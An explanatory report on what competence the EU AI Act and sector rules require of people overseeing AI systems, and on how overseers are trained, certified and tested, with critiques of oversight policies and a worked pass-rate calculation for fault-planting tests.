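The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the most direct duty on competence, requiring deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a breach of any one of most operator duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

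Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will apply even if the standards are late again.

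The high-risk rules also exempt systems that were already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore buy CV-sorting software in November 2027, use it unchanged for years, and never have a duty under Article 26 to find a competent overseer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

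### What the Act leaves undefined

The Act doesn't define competence. It requires no qualification, minimum hours of training or test. It also doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, and Article 26 lets deployers organise the work as they like.

Suppose a company gives a recruiter two hours a day to confirm 400 rejections proposed by CV-sorting software, or 18 seconds for each applicant. The recruiter has read the manual, knows about automation bias and can reverse any rejection with one click. It is unclear whether this arrangement includes "the necessary support". Another company might plant known errors among the rejections, measure how many its recruiters catch, and remove recruiters who catch too few. The results would give that company evidence that its overseers are competent, whereas the first company could make the same claim only without evidence.

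The word "effectively" is just as vague. The Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk systems, but it gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for judging whether they can. It is much easier for a provider to show that an override button exists than to show that people press it at the right times.

Some vagueness is arguably justified, because the same article has to cover radiologists, exam markers and bank staff, and no single certificate would suit them all. That makes official guidelines more important, since they could give examples for each kind of work. The Commission's guidelines already had to explain Article 14, and the Digital Omnibus added Article 26. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, guidance on the high-risk requirements was due during 2026. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general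 principles* (2026), from May, covers which systems count as high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidelines. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

### Ships, cars and aircraft

Articles 4, 14 and 26 don't directly apply to high-risk AI in cars, aircraft, trains or marine equipment, because the EU regulates those products under separate laws. The Digital Omnibus added machinery, including driverless forklifts, to this group. The Commission must write new machinery safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14, and these must apply by August 2028. It must also take those design rules into account when it makes new rules on AI in aviation.

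Neither instruction mentions Article 26. Workplace-safety law still requires an employer with a driverless forklift to train staff, but the AI Act's duty to choose a competent overseer may never apply to that forklift. For many machines that can kill someone in seconds, the overseer's role depends on sector rules.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Its working group agreed that every such ship needs a human master who is responsible for it, however autonomous it is. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, which should prevent two people from each thinking the other is in charge. The international convention on seafarers' training covers people who serve on board. In mid-2025 the IMO was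 still working on competence requirements for personnel, including those in remote control centres. It planned then to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a binding one into force in January 2032.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The car that Uber tested in Tempe wouldn't qualify, because it depended on an operator who watched the road. A "user-in-charge" sits within reach of the controls and must take over if the car signals them to with enough warning. They must hold a driving licence and be fit to drive, but can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If they ignore the signal, they lose that protection when the warning period ends.

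Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge. For these, a licensed company, the "no-user-in-charge operator", will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The British Act leaves most of the details to secondary rules, including what this company must show to get its licence. The government opened a call for evidence on these rules in December 2025 and aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

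The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases the human role on how much the AI does. AI assists a person at Level 1, works with a person as a team at Level 2, and acts much more independently at Level 3. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, including requirements on human factors. The second of its two planned proposals is to fit these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers already need licences and regular checks, so EASA can build on an existing system for proving competence, which most employers lack.

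| Rule | Human role | Competence required | How people must show it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Overseer of a high-risk system | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | Not specified | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IMO code | Master, on board or ashore | Ability to take responsibility for the ship and intervene | Seafarers' certificates on board; still undecided for staff ashore in mid-2025 | Binding version planned for 2032 |
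| Automated Vehicles Act, with a user-in-charge | Person who takes over when the car asks | Qualified and fit to drive | Ordinary driving licence | Planned for late 2027 |
| Automated Vehicles Act, without one | Company that deals with problems on the journey | Left to secondary rules | Operator's licence | Planned for late 2027 |
| EASA proposals | Pilot, controller or other user of the AI | Depends on the role and the level of AI | Existing licences and checks, which later rules may adapt | Proposal only |

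The sector rules are clearer about who is responsible, but not much clearer about what that person must know about AI. For example, an ordinary driving test doesn't cover taking over from a car that has been driving itself for half an hour while the driver read.

### The case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some emphasise that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some try to make the human contribution meaningful, for example through training or explanations. Green argues that all three assume abilities people mostly lack, because the evidence suggests people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.

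If that is right, the rules also create a false sense of security. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and a vendor built it.

The experiments on radiologists and other overseers support much of the first claim, but people who were better judges than the AI improved on its decisions. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the machine is usually right and the overseer has little independent knowledge.

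The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits the second claim fairly well. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator deserved some of the blame, but the NTSB had also faulted Uber.

Some restrictions in EU data-protection law apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to add a token human. The AI Act partly avoids this problem. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The provider must still meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

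Green would replace reliance on the individual overseer with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead. The AI Act has a much weaker version of this. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. They have to describe their oversight measures and send the assessment's results to the authorities, but they don't have to show that the measures catch mistakes.

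### What would make oversight effective?

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they assume that oversight exists to reduce risk and set four conditions for an overseer to be effective: enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

They argue that the first three are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. This suggests an answer to Green's worry about blame. If an overseer couldn't stop the machine, couldn't have known it was wrong or was too exhausted to act on what they knew, the oversight was ineffective and blaming them would be unfair. An organisation could check these conditions before an accident happens.

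The AI Act's wording does well on power and information but poorly on the other two.

| Condition | What the AI Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Ways to override and stop the system, and an overseer with authority | Any requirement that the overseer has enough time |
| Access to relevant information | Understanding of the system's limits and help in interpreting its output | Clear access to evidence other than the machine's output |
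| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | Limits on workload, shift length or boredom |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing explicit | Protection against incentives to approve everything quickly |

The recruiter with 18 seconds for each applicant has the legal power to reverse any rejection. But if the software shows only a score, the recruiter can't tell whether it has misread a CV, and barely has time to open the CV and check. After 200 applicants, even a conscientious recruiter will probably start accepting the software's decisions without checking them.

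Intentions are the hardest to regulate because inspectors can't see them. A court might read "competence" broadly enough to include them, as HSE does when it counts attitude as part of competence, but the Act doesn't require that reading. Inspectors can see incentives, such as whether the company pays its recruiters by the number of rejections they confirm, or questions them only when they disagree with the software. Either practice gives recruiters a reason to let mistakes through.

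## How is this competence taught, tested and certified?

Since the EU's AI Act doesn't say how overseers should prove their competence, an employer who wants proof in late 2026 can look for a university course, an apprenticeship or a professional certificate.

### Courses and apprenticeships

Researchers at the University of York had earlier found very little teaching on the subject anywhere. The university's *Safe AI and Autonomous Systems Training* now lists professional courses in safety engineering, a part-time master's degree in safety-critical systems, and tailored training for companies and regulators. Companies learn how to argue that an autonomous system is safe and how to assure teams that combine people and machines. Regulators learn how to review a proposal to introduce AI. Staff from the National Health Service, HSE and the Department for Transport have taken the training.

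English apprenticeships follow Skills England's occupational standards. Because these standards cover behaviours, they can include speaking up about a bad test result as part of the job. However, research by the Alan Turing Institute for the British government found that existing standards contain the skills AI auditors need, but don't mention AI auditing or specify which combination of skills an auditor should have.

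Skills England has started to describe the behaviour at a more basic level in its Employability Skills Framework, published in October 2026. The framework lists 13 skills for young people in a first job and, under leadership, includes taking responsibility for decisions supported by AI. FE News' *What Skills England's new framework gets right on AI* is positive about this, but raises the question of where young people will practise responsibility if AI takes over the junior tasks that used to help them learn it.

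### What the certificates test

Certificates take less time than a degree, and two membership bodies, IAPP and ISACA, are prominent issuers. IAPP began with people who work on privacy, and ISACA with people who audit computer systems. Both have published new work on AI competence in the past two years, but of different kinds.

IAPP's *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, 2026), published on 30 September, describes jobs but doesn't test anyone. Casovan's team drew on four years of IAPP surveys, outside research, and job profiles that employers posted between January and July 2026. They sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. One part covers executives and the other professionals. Employers can use it to find tasks that nobody in their company is doing. But job advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ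 from what makes AI safer.

Europe has a similar scheme. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies, drafted role profiles for AI professionals. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* matches the published profiles to levels of responsibility and warns that employers should adapt them.

IAPP's exam is a separate product called AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional). ISACA's closest equivalent is AAIA (Advanced in AI Audit).

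| | IAPP's skills framework | IAPP's AIGP | ISACA's AAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| For whom | Employers and people who work in AI governance | Anyone; no entry requirement | Experienced auditors who already hold a recognised audit qualification |
| What it covers | Roles, tasks, skills and knowledge | Law, standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI | Governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), auditing tools and techniques (21%) |
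| How it tests people | It doesn't | 100 multiple-choice questions in 2.75 hours, some based on cases | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours |
| Practical task | None | None | None |
| Renewal | Not applicable | 20 credits of further education over two years | 30 hours of further education over three years |

The exam details come from IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) and ISACA's candidate guide (2025). The AIGP's entry and renewal rules come from *What is AIGP*, a page by Training Camp, which sells courses for the exam.

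The entry requirement for ISACA's AAIA certification matters more than the exam. ISACA requires candidates to hold an active auditing qualification (*How to get AAIA certified*), so an employer knows that a certified person was already a qualified auditor and has since passed a test about AI. Only about 19 of the exam's 90 questions concern how to audit an AI system, and a candidate can pass without opening a data set or questioning a developer.

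The AIGP exam can test knowledge, and its case questions can test some judgement, but it can't establish that a candidate has ever done the work, because it is multiple-choice and anyone may sit it. IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024) nonetheless describes the exam as designed to determine "professional competence and experience".

One recruiter's account suggests that employers value certification but don't treat it as sufficient. Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) describes a search in India for consultants to assess a technology company's uses of AI. The AIGP certification counted in candidates' favour, but the company still trained the consultants it took on thoroughly before giving them live cases.

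Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reports that ISACA already offers AI certificates in security management and risk, and plans one in governance for early 2027. In a 2025 ISACA poll, 32% of respondents said their organisation gave no employees any AI training. ISACA sells training, so it benefits from that finding, but an organisation that trains nobody would probably gain something even from a syllabus tested by multiple choice.

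### Britain's attempt to build a profession

Unlike doctors and lawyers, people who check AI systems have no professional body that decides who may practise and can strike people off. The British government wants to change that.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) deals with firms that independently check other organisations' AI. It estimates that more than 500 companies sell AI assurance in Britain and that the sector employs about 12,500 people, but it finds the quality of their work unclear. In September 2025, the quality of the available AI assurance certificates was hard to judge, and none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, so assessors need to know enough to reject a bad tool.

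Firms told the government they struggled to find people with the full range of skills, which includes machine learning, law, governance and standards. The Turing research found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses cost a lot and offer little of practical use. It also found that technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex systems, while governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy. Both need to understand the sector they audit and the effects of AI on society, so a single exam would have trouble covering all the skills and knowledge required.

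The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms.

Certifying a process, such as a test for bias, would help customers know what they were buying. But experts haven't agreed on the best processes, and a certificate might give the impression that they had. Firms could also find it harder to replace a certified process with a better one. Certification can also be slow and expensive, which would favour large firms. The roadmap cites a scheme for cyber security products that takes six months to a year on average.

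Accrediting a firm means confirming that the whole organisation can do its work competently and impartially. The government thought it would be hard to write requirements to fit all AI assurance firms because their services vary so much, and few suitable standards existed. UKAS was already running a narrower pilot for bodies that certify how a company manages its AI.

The government therefore chose to start with individuals, although it thought that immediately setting up a regulated professional body might be premature too. Starting with individuals is sensible, but some of the objections to certifying firms also apply to certifying people. An exam in AI auditing also has to define the right answers. A code of ethics depends less on settled methods, because an auditor can be required to disclose a conflict of interest whichever test for bias turns out to be best.

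The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial term of one year. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills and competencies framework, and a statement of what information assurers need from their clients. AI auditing will probably be the first specialism with its own certificate, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

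Progress is hard to judge from outside. techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for an event on 28 September, described the code and the skills framework as under way and said the sector still had no agreed competency framework. On 1 December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* still described the consortium as working on the profession. An employer can't yet use the code or the skills framework to choose an auditor.

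*AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a BCS survey in which four in five members wanted recognised ethics training or certification. BCS offers certificates itself, so it has an interest in that result. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, also said that a professional sometimes has to challenge something even when doing so is awkward. Multiple-choice exams tend not to test whether someone will do this.

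Because the register is voluntary, a firm with poor auditors doesn't have to join. The scheme is also meant for people who assess AI systems, so a bus company can't use it to find out whether its remote operators can spot a mistake.

### Forecasting the skills that courses don't teach

Workforce foresighting tries to identify the training needs of jobs that barely exist, much as training needs analysis does for jobs that someone can already describe. Jewell, Sonko and colleagues give an example in *Autonomous Robotics Systems for Operations in Space* (June 2026), which studies robots that will repair and assemble structures in orbit.

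The process starts with workshops for technical specialists, employers and educators. AI tools suggest capabilities that organisations will need, and the experts discuss and edit them. One such capability is "Design thermal controls to maintain robotic system stability". In this study, the groups settled on 61 capabilities, 39 of them new to the project's database. They combined these into 21 future job profiles, such as autonomous operations lead and AI governance lead, and picked nine as priorities.

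Next, software compares each capability with the duties in apprenticeship standards and with a sample of university courses, and scores the best match as a percentage. The team treated any score below about 55% as a gap. By this measure, existing training doesn't adequately cover 15 capabilities, including radiation-tolerant computing and real-time anomaly detection.

The average match of 59% measures how closely descriptions of training resemble descriptions of future work, not the share of necessary skills that graduates have. It appears to cover only the capabilities that passed the threshold. The 15 gaps scored between 50% and 55%, with an average of about 52%, so the capabilities counted as covered scored only about seven points higher on average.

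The study also reports that training covers 75.4% of the capabilities. This is the share that passed, 46 out of 61, so it depends on the threshold. Elsewhere, the study gives the threshold as 48%, which would remove all 15 gaps and raise coverage to 100% without any change to the courses.

The number of gaps also depends on how the experts word the capabilities. Two of the gaps are the capabilities to "configure communication architecture" that gives robots in orbit stable commands and telemetry, and to "design communication links" that do much the same. If the experts had merged them, there would be 14 gaps.

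The team sampled only some universities and left out short courses, so some of the gaps it found may not be real. It also counted everything taught in optional modules, which could hide other gaps because no student could take them all. Jewell and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect the views of the people who attended, and that the method is still developing and may contain errors. Space companies sponsored the study, and they would benefit from more publicly funded training.

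The percentages therefore can't support fine comparisons, such as whether a course with a 53% fit is better than one with 50%. The broader findings are more believable because they don't depend on where the team set the threshold for each capability. Much of the relevant teaching comes from a few master's degrees, such as Cranfield's in robotics, which require a good first degree. Only two apprenticeship standards fit adequately, and the government has stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships, the most advanced kind, for all but the youngest learners. A catalogue of space training listed just seven options for robotics.

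Jewell and colleagues also conclude that courses can hardly convey the experience needed to solve problems with real machines, so they recommend placements and projects with employers. Foresighting doesn't estimate how many people an industry will need, so that requires a separate forecast. The best check on the method would be to see in five years how many of the 21 jobs exist and which skills the people in them lack.

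### Which test would show that someone can do the job?

Nobody seems to have compared ways of testing people who oversee learned systems, so the table is based on what each method requires a candidate to do.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Whether the candidate knows the facts and can do the calculations | Whether they would notice a problem that no question points to |
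| Portfolio | What kinds of work they have taken part in | How much of it colleagues or AI agents did |
| Interview | Whether they can explain and defend their decisions | Whether they can find a fault, as opposed to discussing one well |
| Simulator with planted faults | How many faults they catch, and how many false alarms they raise | Whether they stay alert when nobody is testing them |
| Supervised practice | What they habitually do, including under pressure from a deadline | How they handle faults too rare to occur during the period |

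An exam could describe the stop-sign detector that made no mistakes in 3,000 frames from 30 drives, ask what failure rate the result supports, and offer four answers, one of which takes the 30 drives into account. A candidate might pick that answer yet never think to ask about drives when a real report mentions only the frames. A better test would give the candidate the whole report and ask whether to approve the detector.

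Studies of doctors and pilots also suggest that attending a course or passing an exam may not show how well someone handles faulty information. In Pakistan, wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI, so a certificate of attendance would have been weak evidence of their ability to resist it. Most of the pilots in Casner's study responded badly to faulty instruments, and an exam on the correct procedure might not have revealed this.

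The test most likely to predict whether an overseer will catch a machine's mistakes is therefore one in which they have to catch some. But it needs plenty of faults. Suppose an employer wants people who catch 80% of faults, plants 10 in a simulator and passes anyone who finds at least eight. If the faults are equally hard and independent, the chance that someone with a true hit rate of 60% will pass is:

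45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

One in six of these weaker candidates would therefore pass, and about one in three of those who do catch 80% of faults would fail. With 50 faults and a pass mark of 36, only about 5% of the weaker group would pass and 6% of the stronger group would fail.

A test with 50 faults is also hard to make realistic. If the real machine is wrong once in 100 decisions, the test would take about 5,000 decisions. To shorten it, examiners would have to make faults far more common than they are in service, and candidates who expect a fault every few minutes will look harder. A simulator can show whether people can find faults, but it is a poor guide to whether they will still be looking in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

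To test alertness as well as skill, an employer needs to observe ordinary work. It could plant errors in that work at a low rate, with a safeguard to stop them doing harm. Getting a usable measurement for one person takes months, so this method suits people who already have the job. New staff could work under supervision in the meantime, as the IET's older scheme required.

Written exams are still useful because they are cheap and can identify candidates who don't know what data leakage is before anyone spends a day in a simulator with them. An interview works best alongside a portfolio. For example, if a candidate submits a safety argument that an AI agent drafted, an assessor can ask which claim is weakest and what evidence would overturn it.

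IAPP and ISACA are well placed to find out what their exams predict. A year after an exam, either could ask a few hundred people who passed to review AI systems with planted flaws, and check whether those with higher marks found more of the flaws.

### How often should people be tested again?

Neither the AAIA nor the AIGP relies on a second exam for renewal. ISACA requires AAIA holders to complete at least 10 hours of AI-related education a year, or under 12 minutes a week, according to its page *How do I maintain my AAIA?* These hours may also count towards their other ISACA certificates. Holders must also keep their original audit qualification active. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US government database, confirms that they don't have to resit the exam. The AIGP requires 20 credits over two years, which is about the same amount of education.

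Further education can keep people informed about new standards, but attending it doesn't show that they still check outputs properly. For example, an auditor could attend every webinar while getting worse at finding bad labels.

No single interval between tests would suit everything an overseer has to know and do. Knowledge of a particular model can go out of date the day its developer retrains it. An examiner who tested only hand flying in the pilots Casner studied would have missed their trouble with navigation.

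It would therefore make sense to give overseers a short test after events such as a major update to the model, a move to a new operating domain or a long absence from work. Overseers also need regularly scheduled tests on rare emergencies, because ordinary work gives them no practice at handling these. Aviation's existing checks could include an exercise in which the AI fails.

An employer with enough staff could use its own results to set the interval between tests. It could test everyone after training, then retest a randomly chosen half after six months and the other half after a year, using new faults of similar difficulty. If scores held steady at six months but had fallen at a year, a yearly test would be too late.
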